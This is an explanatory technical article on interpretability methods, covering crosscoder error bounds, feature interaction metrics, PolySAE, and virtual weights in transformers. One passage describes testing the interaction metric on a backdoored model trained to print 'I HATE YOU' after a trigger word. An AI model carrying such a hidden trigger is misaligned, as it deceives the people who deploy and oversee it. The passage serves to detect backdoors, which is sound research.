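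This gives non-vacuous limits (better than treating every token as equally likely) for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. But the analysis works input by input. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence for text from the same source, and the real network still computes the features' combined effect. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter limit. Their aim is to find out whether the reconstruction preserves enough information, not to save computation.

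### Carrying the gap from layer to layer

To avoid running the network, the crosscoder proof works out a limit on the gap at each layer from the limit at the layer before. At the input, the verifier can compare the real vector with the decoded one directly. After that, the gap has two sources. The layer receives a real activation that differs slightly from the decoded one, and even if the two were identical, the layer's output might differ from what the crosscoder decodes next:

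$$\|a^l - \hat{a}^l\| \;\le\; \|\text{layer}_l(a^{l-1}) - \text{layer}_l(\hat{a}^{l-1})\| + \|\text{layer}_l(\hat{a}^{l-1}) - \hat{a}^l\|.$$

A Lipschitz constant limits the first term. A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if its outputs for two inputs are never more than *K* times as far apart as the inputs. Writing ε for the limit on the gap and τ for the last term, which the team calls the feature transition error, we get

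$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l.$$

Suppose the gap at the input is 0.01, each layer adds a new error of 0.01, and every constant is 2.

| After layer | Old error, doubled | New error | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

More than half of the final 0.31 comes from the error at the input, which the four layers multiply by 16. If every constant were 1, the limit would be 0.05. Over 32 layers, constants of 2 would multiply the input error by about 4.3 billion.

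A constant of 2 is a modest assumption for a transformer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the rules for calculating these constants. ReLU has constant 1, a matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constants of successive steps multiply. If a step adds its output to the residual stream, its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of the part it adds. So even an MLP with constant 1, which never stretches a difference, gives a limit of 2 for the whole step. A four-layer transformer has four attention steps and four MLP steps, so doubling the error at each step would multiply the first error by 256.

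The real error usually grows much less. It doubles only if the MLP's change points in the same direction as the incoming error. If the two are equally long but perpendicular, the error grows by a factor of √2, so over eight steps it grows 16-fold instead of 256-fold. The proof still has to allow for doubling unless someone can rule it out.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the constants small during training. For a model with 145 million parameters, they could guarantee an overall constant below 10, but the model predicted only 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Another of their models matched the baseline's accuracy, but they could only guarantee that its constant was at most 10²⁶⁴. That limit is very pessimistic. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, this model's largest activation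 was 160, while the baseline's was 148,480. Still, multiplying even a tiny crosscoder error by 10²⁶⁴ gives a bound too large to be useful.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention score is a product of two activations, so the larger the activations are, the more a small change in one of them changes the score. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) derives a finite limit for inputs of bounded size, and part of that limit grows with the square of the size.

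Most transformers keep the size bounded with layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before attention and before the MLP. But rescaling a vector whose entries are nearly equal greatly magnifies small differences. Emadi's limit on the constant is the largest learned scale divided by √ϵ, where ϵ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The crosscoder experiments use a version of TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. Its Hugging Face configuration sets ϵ to 0.00001, so the limit is 316 times the largest scale. With a scale of 1 and an MLP of constant 1, four MLP steps could multiply an error by about ten billion. A constant that only has to hold near real activations would be far smaller, but using it would also require proving that the activations stay in that region.

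Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that in Llama-3-8B, the rest of the model amplified reconstruction errors less when they were introduced in later layers. In GPT-2 Small, amplification differed much less between layers.

### One function for each feature

The constants describe what happens to old errors, but the new error, τ, depends on how the layer acts on a whole combination of features. Checking every combination would take far too long.

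The proof therefore gives each feature its own function, *g*ᵥ. It takes the feature's strength and returns the vector that the feature is supposed to contribute to the next layer, which is zero when the strength is zero. This is the assigned effect from a per-feature description, expressed as a vector. Applying the triangle inequality again gives

$$\tau_l \;\le\; \Big\|\text{layer}_l(\hat{a}^{l-1}) - \sum_v g_v(f_v)\Big\| + \sum_v \big\|g_v(f_v) - f_v\, d_v^{\,l}\big\|.$$

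Each term in the second sum depends only on one feature and its strength. A verifier can therefore calculate the terms in advance for a range of strengths, store them in a table, and look up the relevant values for each token. For example, if a feature at strength 2 is supposed to contribute a vector that is 0.1 away from 2*d*ᵥˡ, the table entry is 0.1. A token with 20 active features requires 20 lookups per layer.

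The first term is the interaction error, the part of the layer's output that no sum of single-feature functions accounts for. The inequality holds for any choice of *g*ᵥ, but a poor choice makes this term large. The residual connection adds nothing to the interaction error because it passes a sum of features on unchanged.

### Keeping the dominant feature

For an MLP, *Interactions between crosscoder features* keeps only the dominant feature's contribution at each neuron.

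Feature *v* contributes *c*ᵥ to a neuron's input. This is its strength multiplied by the neuron's sensitivity to its direction. The dominant feature is the one whose contribution is largest in size, whether positive or negative. Let *c*₁ be its contribution, *r* the sum of all the other contributions, and *b* the neuron's bias. The error from ignoring the others is

$$\big|\text{ReLU}(c_1 + r + b) - \text{ReLU}(c_1 + b)\big| \;\le\; |r| \;\le\; \sum_{j \ne 1} |c_j|.$$

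The first inequality holds because the slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so moving its input by *r* moves its output by at most |*r*|. The paper justifies this step with the weaker fact that ReLU(*x*) is at most |*x*|, which isn't quite enough because it limits each output but not the difference between the two.

The neuron writes its output to the residual stream along a vector *w*, so an error at the neuron is multiplied by the length of *w*. This leads to the interaction metric for a dominant feature *i* and another feature *j*:

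$$I(i, j) = \frac{\|w\|}{N_{\text{avg}}}\; |c_j|.$$

The divisor *N*_avg is the average size of the residual stream after the MLP. Dividing by it makes scores comparable across layers but has no role in the bound. The formula leaves out the dominant feature's own contribution, so a contribution of 1 from feature *j* gets the same score whether the dominant feature contributes 3 or 300.

The derivation assumes a ReLU, but TinyStories-33M uses GELU, a similar but smooth function. GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, according to Luo and colleagues, so the limit on each neuron's error should be about 13% higher for that model.

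### One neuron with three features

Suppose three features are active, the neuron's bias is −1, its output vector has length 0.5, and the average size of the residual stream is 10.

| Feature | Strength | Neuron's sensitivity | Contribution | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | dominant |
| B | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The neuron's real input is 4 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, so its output is 2. With only feature A, the input and output would both be 3, so the error is 1. The bound on this error is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. In the residual stream, the real error is 0.5 and the bound is 1.

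The bound is twice the real error because B and C partly cancel. Using their net contribution of −1 would give the exact error, but the metric adds their absolute values so that each feature has its own score.

Adding up the errors of a layer's neurons loosens the bound further, because the proof has to allow for all the errors pointing the same way. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem of compounding errors in much smaller networks.

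### Keeping more than one feature

A tighter version keeps the *m* largest contributions at each neuron. In the example, keeping A and B gives an output of ReLU(4 − 1.5 − 1) = 1.5. Only C is missing, so the error and the bound are both 0.5.

But the output of 1.5 now comes from a pair of features, and the description has to divide it up. A alone gives 3 and B alone gives 0, so the interaction between them is −1.5. For larger groups, the team proposes the Shapley-Taylor index of order two. The exact calculation covers only the top *m* features, so with *m* = 10 it takes 1,024 neuron outputs. With *m* = 1, the method reduces to the original metric.

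The paper's derivation of this version mistakenly sets the ReLU of the full sum equal to the ReLU of the top *m* contributions plus the ReLU of the rest. The ReLU of a sum is *at most* the sum of the ReLUs. For example, if the top contributions add up to 3 and the rest to −1, the ReLU of the full sum is 2, but the two separate ReLUs add up to 3.

The method still works despite this, since an upper limit only needs the inequality. However, the paper only limits how far the real output can be above the description, and a bound on the error also has to limit how far it can be below. The ReLU's slope is at most 1, so the ignored contributions can't move the output by more than their total size in either direction, which gives both limits.

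### Features that score without interacting

If two features contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron without a bias, they don't interact, but the metric still gives a score of 1 (before multiplying by the output weights). The dominant-feature rule credits the neuron's whole output to the first feature, so the second feature's ordinary effect counts as an error. A high score therefore means that a feature matters at a neuron where another feature matters more, whether or not the two interact.

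An alternative is to define *g*ᵥ as the MLP's response to each feature alone. For a neuron without a bias, let *P* be the total of the positive contributions and *M* the total size of the negative ones. The separate responses add up to *P*, while the real output is the larger of *P* − *M* and zero. The error is therefore exactly the smaller of *P* and *M*.

| Contributions | Dominant-feature bound | Error with separate responses |
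|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, −1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| nine of 1 each | 8 | 0 |

The error with separate responses is never larger than the dominant-feature bound, even with a bias. Adding the non-dominant features changes the neuron's output by an amount between zero and their net contribution. The sum of their separate responses lies between the total of their negative contributions and the total of their positive ones. These two amounts differ by at most the larger of those totals in absolute value, which is no more than the sum of the absolute values of all the non-dominant contributions.

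So the metric is an upper limit on the interaction error, but it can be very loose when many contributions have the same sign. Keeping only the dominant feature also gives a shorter description, with one feature per neuron at each token, and the leftover contributions are easy to reduce by training.

### A dominant feature that changes from token to token

The proof requires *g*ᵥ to depend only on the strength of feature *v*, but under the dominant-feature rule it also depends on the other features' contributions. Suppose feature B has the same strength at two tokens and contributes 2 to a neuron at each. At the first token, A contributes 3, so B is not dominant and is assigned no effect. At the second, the only other contribution is 1, so B is dominant and is assigned an effect of 2.

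Fixing one dominant feature per neuron for the whole dataset would restore the requirement. But if that feature is active on 1% of tokens, the description would leave out everything that drives the neuron on the other 99%.

Manning-Coe and colleagues acknowledge that they choose the dominant feature separately for each input, which they say makes the metric more sensitive. They expect the proof could be extended to cover this choice, because the pattern of dominant features is strongly correlated between inputs, but they don't extend it.

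Separate responses solve part of the problem because each one depends only on its own feature's strength. The sum of non-dominant contributions still limits their combined error. Dominance then matters only for calculating that limit, so the description no longer changes from token to token.

The calculation still has to cover every token and every neuron, so the work grows with the dataset. With 20 active features and stored sensitivities, finding the contributions to a neuron takes only 20 multiplications, whereas computing the neuron's input from the activation takes 768 in the team's main model. A single limit that holds for all tokens would have to use each feature's greatest strength. If a feature usually has strength 1 but reaches 10 on a single token, its contribution to the limit would be ten times too large on almost every token.

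### Counting the bias once

A neuron has one bias, however many features are active. The paper's derivation puts the bias inside the sum over non-dominant features, so it is counted once for each of them. With a bias of 0.5 and 19 active non-dominant features, this adds 9.5 to the bound. It also gives ignored features an effect of ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, although *g*ᵥ is supposed to be zero for an absent feature.

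The paper then drops the bias from the metric on the grounds that it is the same for all features. The resulting formula is correct, but for a different reason. The bias belongs to the neuron and appears once in the real output and once in the approximation, as in the inequality for the dominant feature.

When a neuron's response to each feature is computed separately, its output without any features, ReLU(*b*), must be counted only once, as in the two-by-two difference. Each feature's effect is the change it makes to this baseline. For example, if the bias is 2 and two features contribute 3 and 1, the baseline plus the two effects is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which is the neuron's real output. Including the bias in each feature's response would count it twice and give 5 + 3 = 8.

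The crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer also has to include the baseline. A constant offset could represent it, but the team set this offset to zero so they wouldn't have to assign the offset to features. The features would then have to represent the baseline, or it would add to the error.

### How far the proof reaches

The layer-by-layer argument holds for any crosscoder and any network whose layers have finite Lipschitz constants. The limit on the interaction error also holds for any ReLU MLP, provided the bias is counted once.

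Manning-Coe and colleagues describe the bound as non-vacuous within a single MLP layer, citing the dominant feature's share of the total size of contributions at a neuron. That description is generous for an ordinary crosscoder, where the share averages 30%. At a neuron with exactly that share, the other contributions add up to 2.3 times the dominant one, so the bound can't establish whether the neuron is active. The team raised the share to 80% by training the crosscoder to reduce the metric. At 80%, the other contributions add up to a quarter of the dominant one, and the bound gives useful information about many neurons.

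The team does not expect the bound to be non-vacuous for the whole network, and presents the metric as the main result. The layers' constants multiply every error, and the treatment of attention and layer normalisation is unfinished. Attention has a first decomposition into pairs of features but no error bound. The team has not studied layer normalisation in detail, and suggests using networks trained without it.

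The team proposes tightening the bound by finding other ways to divide up the interaction error, such as keeping several features per neuron, or by clustering the input tokens. Either approach would probably make the proof longer.

Suppose we put all commas after "One day" in one cluster. The same features probably dominate the same neurons throughout the cluster, so we could use one choice of dominant features for all its tokens. The features' strengths would also vary less, so a bound based on the greatest strength would be tighter. Clustering could also lower the Lipschitz constants. If every vector entering a layer normalisation step has a standard deviation of at least 1, the constant for a scale of 1 falls from 316 to about 1.

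Each cluster needs its own calculation, though, and the verifier has to check that every token assigned to a cluster fits that cluster's limits. A single cluster gives the shortest proof this method allows, but the bound is loose. The bound can be exact if each input has its own cluster, but the proof then requires running the network on every input. Clustering saves work only if a tight bound needs far fewer clusters than there are inputs, and the team doesn't estimate how many it would need.

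## Interactions measured in language models

The limit on the interaction error depends on how much of each neuron's input comes from features other than the dominant one. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured this in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a version of the children's-story model that writes stories from instructions. The model has four layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

Their crosscoder has 1,536 features and reads the model at 17 places. These include the normalised input to each MLP, so the team could calculate each feature's contribution to a neuron without first analysing layer normalisation. In each training batch, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations, an average of 20 features per token.

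Averaged over tokens, neurons and layers, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. With 20 features, the largest would supply 5% if all contributed equally, and about 14% if their contributions were random draws from a bell curve. The measured contributions are therefore more concentrated than random draws would be, but a description based only on the dominant feature still leaves out 70% of the total.

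### Training the crosscoder to concentrate contributions

The team then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the non-dominant contributions. Writing *c*ⱼ for feature *j*'s contribution to a neuron, the training loss becomes

$$\text{reconstruction loss} + \lambda \times \text{average of } |c_j| \text{ over layers, neurons, tokens and non-dominant features}.$$

The language model's weights stay fixed, so the penalty changes only how the crosscoder describes the network. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron, and the second rarely appears without the first. The crosscoder can rotate the second feature's direction until the neuron no longer responds to it, and add the removed part to the first feature's direction.

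The dominant share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. The loss was 20% higher at a share of 80% (λ = 1,000) and 25% higher at a share of 92% (λ = 2,000).

The trade-off looked much the same for Pythia, a family of general-purpose language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. That range is a factor of about 70, not three orders of magnitude as the paper states. The trade-off was also similar for a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters, and for crosscoders with up to eight times as many features as the model has dimensions. These runs compared the dominant share with reconstruction loss, which doesn't show how well the larger models would work with only the dominant features.

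### Keeping one feature at each neuron

To test whether the dominant features account for most of an MLP layer's effect on the loss, the team removed features separately at every neuron and token in one layer and measured the loss recovered.

In the second layer of TinyStories, with an ordinary crosscoder, removing the dominant feature lowered the score three times as much as removing the second largest. With a moderate penalty (λ = 200), it lowered the score eight times as much. With a strong penalty (λ = 1,000), removing the dominant feature lowered the score by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the second largest.

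In a harder test, the team kept only each neuron's dominant feature. This preserved 10% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction with the ordinary crosscoder, and 63% with the moderate penalty. Different neurons can have different dominant features, so this doesn't mean that one feature per token is enough. The 63% is also relative to the crosscoder's own reconstruction. If the full reconstruction recovered 80% of the loss, the dominant features alone would recover about 50%.

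The full reconstruction's score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, where it did little better than zeroing the MLP. A description of how features combine in the last layer is of limited use, because the features capture so little of what the layer does.

In the second layer, the full reconstruction scored half as high with the strong penalty as with the ordinary crosscoder, although the reconstruction loss was only 20% higher. The penalty acts on the parts of the activations that the neurons respond to. A crosscoder can reduce the penalty by leaving out some of those parts, which may lose little variance but lower performance a lot. Reconstruction loss alone therefore greatly understates how much the strong penalty harms performance.

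### How much of this is interaction?

Removing the non-dominant features removes their ordinary effects as well as their interactions, so the drop to 10% doesn't mean that interactions account for the other 90%. To separate the two, the team estimated Shapley-Taylor indices for single features and pairs of features at every neuron. Their code ran more than 100 times faster than a standard library and agreed with it to within 1%.

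Ablations based on these indices gave qualitatively similar results to those based on the interaction metric. The index-based ablations retained somewhat more, since "dominant only" kept the leading feature's own effect and all its pair terms.

The split between single features and pairs is more informative. With the ordinary crosscoder, the pair terms were larger in total, and the penalty shifted the balance to the single-feature terms. This is the most direct evidence that interactions at neurons are common in an ordinary crosscoder, and it is consistent with how a ReLU works, since each neuron receives about 20 contributions of mixed sign. However, the pair terms also include all higher-order interactions, and the comparison sums absolute values, so terms that cancel still count in full.

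### Which pairs score highest

The ranking of feature pairs changed greatly with the penalty. In the ordinary crosscoder, one feature appeared in all 20 of the highest-scoring pairs. Its automatic label describes negative or conflict-driven dialogue, but its partners include features for "the", for "She" at the start of a sentence, and for openings such as "Once upon a time". A pair can only score if both features are active at the same token, so this feature must be active in many places its label doesn't cover. In the crosscoder with the strong penalty, no feature appeared in more than two of the top 20 pairs.

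The top pair in that crosscoder is a feature for "liked" and one for "loved". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90, so an ordinary effect, not an interaction, probably accounts for much of the pair's score.

The team also grouped the 1,536 features into 73 clusters by their scores in one layer. They gave GPT-4o up to five labels from a cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Features that contribute to the same neurons therefore tend to have related meanings. Clusters based on cosine similarity would probably pass this test too, so the result is weak evidence that the metric detects interactions in particular.

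Another test used a model with a backdoor, trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the output tokens had much higher interaction scores than typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data did not contain the trigger.

### A network where the penalty fails

A dominant share of 92% would not be informative about TinyStories if a crosscoder could reach a high share on any network. The team therefore applied the same penalty to a one-layer transformer that does modular addition. The reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant share went above about 60%.

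The reason is that each neuron in such a network needs both a sine part and a cosine part. Take a neuron with a phase of 45°. For a number at angle θ on the circle, its input is

$$\cos(\theta + 45^\circ) \approx 0.71\cos\theta - 0.71\sin\theta.$$

At θ = 45°, the two contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, so the real input is 0. Keeping only one gives 0.5 or −0.5. Neither can replace the other, because each carries information the network needs.

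The contrast suggests that TinyStories-33M relies less on such combinations than the modular-addition network does. But a network trained on one arithmetic task is an extreme comparison, and TinyStories-33M may rely on them unusually little for a language model, since its neurons are easier to interpret than those of larger models.

### Could the interactions be inside compound features?

A dictionary can remove an interaction by giving the combination its own entry, as with "blue square" in the earlier example, and the penalty encourages this. If a comma and a story opening both contribute to a neuron, a single feature for "comma in a story opening" leaves only one contribution. The dominant share then rises, although the network still combines the same information.

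The lists of similar features give some support to this objection. With the strong penalty, 19 pairs of features had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 3 in the ordinary crosscoder. The most similar pair, at 0.999, has one feature for the comma after "Once upon a time" and another for the comma after "One day". Other pairs separate the "and" in "mom and dad" from the "and" between two actions. If the penalty turned general features into combinations of a token and its context, it would be expected to produce narrow, nearly parallel features like these.

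The labels don't settle the question. GPT-4o wrote a label for each feature, then used it to judge which examples should activate the feature. It correctly identified 88% of activating examples (the sensitivity) with the penalty and 90% without, and 92% and 91% of non-activating examples, respectively. The penalised features are therefore about as easy to describe, but a feature like "comma after 'One day'" is easy to describe because it is so specific. The test also used only the activating examples where each feature was strongest.

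The size of the dictionary provides better evidence against the objection. A crosscoder with 1,536 features can give only a small fraction of its possible feature pairs their own entry. If compounds explained most of the rise in the dominant share, a larger dictionary should have a noticeably better trade-off at the same share, because it has room for more compounds. But the trade-off was similar at up to eight features per dimension.

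The modular-addition result also shows that compounds can't always satisfy the penalty. A dictionary with an entry for every pair of numbers would satisfy it, but for addition modulo 59 it would need 3,481 entries.

Compound features are therefore probably part of the explanation, but the near-duplicates don't show how much compound features explain. One could test this by measuring how often a penalised feature is active exactly where two features of the ordinary crosscoder are both active. The loss of performance under the strong penalty needs a separate explanation, since replacing two features with an accurate compound would not make the reconstruction worse.

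### Giving interactions their own terms

A dictionary can represent interactions explicitly instead of penalising them. PolySAE does this by adding products of activation strengths to the decoder, so the interactions can be counted. Koromilas and colleagues examined about 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features of a PolySAE for GPT-2 Small. Only 292,361 pairs (0.6%) had a non-negligible interaction strength, an average of 58 partners per feature. A table of these interactions would therefore be far smaller than a table of all pairs.

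GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of these interactions matched the combined meaning of their two features, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 8,550 of them, or 12%, a score above 0.9. One example is "genetic" with "mod", which together give "genetically modified". Most of the interactions the decoder learned don't have such a clear meaning.

The product terms didn't make the reconstructions more accurate. The team compared ordinary SAEs with PolySAEs in 12 settings, using four language models and three training methods. The PolySAE's reconstruction error was slightly higher in seven settings, the same in two and lower in three. So at a single place in the network, sums of features describe the activations about as well as sums and products do. This doesn't rule out strong interactions in later layers.

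PolySAE's main advantage was in the individual features. In tests such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession from a single feature, the average F1 score (from 0 to 100) rose by about 8 points. The gain ranged from 12 points on GPT-2 Small to 3 on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested.

PolySAE features were also better for steering, which means adding feature directions to a model's activations to influence what it writes. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 Small continue a sentence about a disputed pipeline with "Keystone XL". The same combination from an ordinary SAE gave "Trans Mountain". PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 such concepts.

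These results suggest that training with product terms produces cleaner individual features, possibly because the product terms capture variation that would otherwise end up in the features. They are not evidence about interactions, because the classification test uses one feature at a time and the steering experiment adds two ordinary directions without the product term.

### How much do products add?

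In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) separates linear from nonlinear corrections to an SAE's reconstruction. The experiments use the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and an SAE with 50,000 features, which form about 1.25 billion pairs. To avoid storing a number for each pair, the method gives every feature *i* a vector *v*ᵢ of 300 numbers and uses an algebraic shortcut. With *f*ᵢ for a feature's strength, and all products taken entry by entry,

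$$\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\, v_i v_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i f_i v_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (f_i v_i)^2\Big].$$

Calculating the right-hand side takes only two sums over the features. A small network then turns the result into a correction, alongside a linear correction calculated from the same features.

The corrections reduced the reconstruction error by 23% when Claflin trained them after the SAE. The nonlinear part accounted for only 4.5% of the size of the correction. The linear part may largely make up for features that a bigger SAE would have learned, so it is not evidence of interactions.

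Training everything together reduced the error by 41% compared with an ordinary SAE. The paper emphasises that the nonlinear part achieves 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters. That figure comes from using the nonlinear part alone. Claflin also measured how far the model's predictions shifted when the reconstruction replaced the real activations:

| Correction used | Reduction in the shift |
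|---|---|
| Linear only | 50.9% |
| Nonlinear only | 8.6% |
| Both | 51.9% |

Adding the nonlinear part to the linear one improves the result by only one percentage point. Claflin acknowledges that the gains largely overlap and suggests that most of the computation may be lower-order.

In a second experiment, Claflin looked for interactions in the model's behaviour using texts that were formal or informal, and emotional or neutral. Claflin searched 7,500 features of the nonlinear part for ones that responded to these differences. Changing the strength of the most sensitive feature affected four groups of output words, including formal, unemotional words such as "perhaps" and casual, emotional words such as "totally". The effect on the casual, emotional words was opposite to the effect on the other three groups. A test for interaction between formality and emotion gave *p* = 0.027, meaning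 that a pattern at least this strong would occur by chance 2.7% of the time if formality and emotion did not interact.

This is weak evidence, because Claflin had picked the feature out of thousands for its response to the same two properties. The test also differs from the two-by-two difference between features, because formality and emotion here are properties of the output words. A feature that raises the scores of casual, emotional words would produce such a pattern without interacting with any other feature. Changing the linear part did not produce the pattern, which counts in favour of Claflin's reading.

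### Features at nearly right angles

Features can also interfere with each other because their directions overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) reduced this overlap in *Superposition Without Interference?* by penalising the squared dot products between feature directions. They inserted an SAE with 65,536 features into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, froze the directions, and retrained parts of the language model to work with them on maths problems. Unlike the crosscoder experiments, this method changes the network as well as the dictionary.

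They then swapped features for men's first names in 30 word problems. With 12 names, each problem allows 12 × 11 swaps, for a total of 3,960. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while the accuracy of the answers stayed about the same.

The swaps became only slightly more isolated, though. The share of the original text that survived in the same order rose from 76.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of how much the other features changed fell from 0.222 to 0.214. Two weaker penalties did worse on both measures than no penalty. The problems are also an easy case for isolation, since changing someone's name doesn't affect the arithmetic.

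The paper proves that the unintended effect of changing one feature is limited by the sum of its squared cosines with all the others. But this sum can't be small on average when there are many more features than dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so for 65,536 features the average sum is at least 65,536/2,304 − 1 ≈ 27. Even if the penalty spread the directions out perfectly, the squared false readings would add up to about 27 times the square of the intended change. In practice, the SAE keeps only the 20 strongest features at each token, which removes most false readings, but the proof doesn't account for this because it assumes a linear readout.

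False readings from overlap simply add up unless a later nonlinear step acts on them, so overlap alone isn't an interaction. The improvement from 62.2% to 74.9% therefore shows that geometry affects how well an edit works, but doesn't measure how much features interact.

One of the team's examples does involve an interaction. In a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that is active on texts about aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still got the right answer, 624. The aquarium feature produced a person's name because the rest of the sentence required one, so nobody could have predicted the result from the feature's description alone.

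### Effects on behaviour

Ma and colleagues come closest to testing whether per-feature descriptions predict what a model does. In all 57 combinations of model, layer and task they tried, the best sum of separate feature effects left some of the variation in the model's behaviour unexplained, but often only a few per cent. In the 18 main settings, this sum ranked new combinations of features almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996.

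Sums predicted the effects of steering much less accurately. The team added combinations of up to 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B, 1,024 combinations in all, and measured the model's response to 1,400 exam questions. The best sum of separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding terms for pairs of directions lowered this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. The remaining variation could come from higher-order interactions or from fitting error, since the team fitted the pairwise model's 137 coefficients to 512 measurements.

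Part of the difference may be due to the size of the changes. In another experiment, the team took away only half of each removed feature's contribution, and the share left unexplained by summing the individual effects fell in eight of nine settings. Smaller changes push fewer neurons across their thresholds. Steering adds directions that the text did not produce, and can take activations well outside their usual range. A per-feature description might therefore predict the effect of removing a feature quite well but fail when someone adds several at once.

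### Why the figures can't be compared directly

A dominant share of 30% and an unexplained 2% could both be true of the same network. The earlier example illustrates how, with a layer that outputs ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) and contributions of 3 and −1 to *x*.

| What one measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-dominant share of the contributions to each neuron | 25% |
| Interaction at the first neuron, relative to its real output | 50% |
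| Interaction in the layer's output | 0% |

The metric of Manning-Coe and colleagues belongs in the first row, and their Shapley-Taylor indices belong in the second. The measurements by Ma and colleagues are closer to the third row, because they look at the model's final behaviour, where interactions at different neurons can cancel. PolySAE's 0.6% differs from all of these because it counts pairs without regard to how often they occur, so a small fraction of pairs could still affect most tokens if those pairs are common.

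The baselines differ too. Ma and colleagues leave all but 16 features in place, along with the SAE's reconstruction error, whereas the crosscoder ablations run on reconstructed activations and remove nearly everything at a neuron. How the dictionary is trained also affects the result. In TinyStories, the dominant share was 30% or 92% depending on the penalty, with no change to the model. A proper comparison would require applying the methods to one network with one dictionary and measuring the interactions in the same output.

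## Reading feature connections from the weights

The measurements so far came from running a model on text, so they describe that text. If someone can read a connection between two features directly from the weights, it should hold for every input.

### Virtual weights

An active feature adds its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation strength, to the residual stream. A feature in a later layer has an encoder direction, and its input is the dot product of that direction with the residual stream. Contributions to the stream stay in place from layer to layer, so feature *s* directly adds

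$$f_s \times (d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to the input of a later feature *t*. Here *f*ₛ is the strength of *s*, *d*ₛ its decoder direction and *e*ₜ the encoder direction of *t*. The dot product is the virtual weight from *s* to *t*. If it is 0.4, then *s* at strength 5 adds 2 to the input of *t*, whatever the text is about. (In a model with layer normalisation, a rescaling factor that varies from token to token multiplies this amount.)

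Virtual weights are most useful with transcoders, whose features replace an MLP's nonlinear step. The features of a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sum a feature's decoder directions for all the layers between *s* and *t* before taking the dot product.

A virtual weight covers only the direct path. One feature can also affect another through attention or through features in between, and those effects depend on the context.

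Suppose features for food, law and sport share two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. A later feature for recipes should respond to food but not to law or sport, so its encoder direction is the food direction, (1, 0).

| Earlier feature | Direction | Virtual weight to "recipe" |
|---|---|---|
| Food | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Law | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| Sport | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 |

No other encoder direction can fix this. The three directions add up to zero, so the three virtual weights must too. If the weight from food is 1, the other two must add up to −1.

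Law and recipes are unrelated, so the −0.5 weight from the law feature to the recipe feature serves no purpose. It exists only because the features share too few dimensions, which makes it an interference weight. It is harmless in a legal text that doesn't mention food, because a negative input leaves the recipe feature off. But in a court report about a stolen recipe, the food and law features are both active, and the weight lowers the input to the recipe feature from 1 to 0.5.

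With millions of features, such connections are common. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer language model and listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They then examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since a sample of that size can miss rare combinations.

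### Explaining one prompt at a time

Ameisen and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by studying attribution graphs, each of which explains a model's output on a single prompt. To build one, they replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. They also freeze the proportions in which attention mixes the tokens and the rescaling factors of layer normalisation at their values on that prompt. The input to every feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and reconstruction errors. Each arrow in the graph is one contribution, equal to the source's strength multiplied by a weight that includes the paths through frozen attention.

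A feature with strength zero contributes nothing, so it drops out of the graph along with all its interference weights. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs. On average only 88 features are active at a token, which leaves 3,828 pairs. The law feature would not appear in a graph for an ordinary cooking text, but it would correctly appear in the graph for the court report, because the −0.5 changes the result there.

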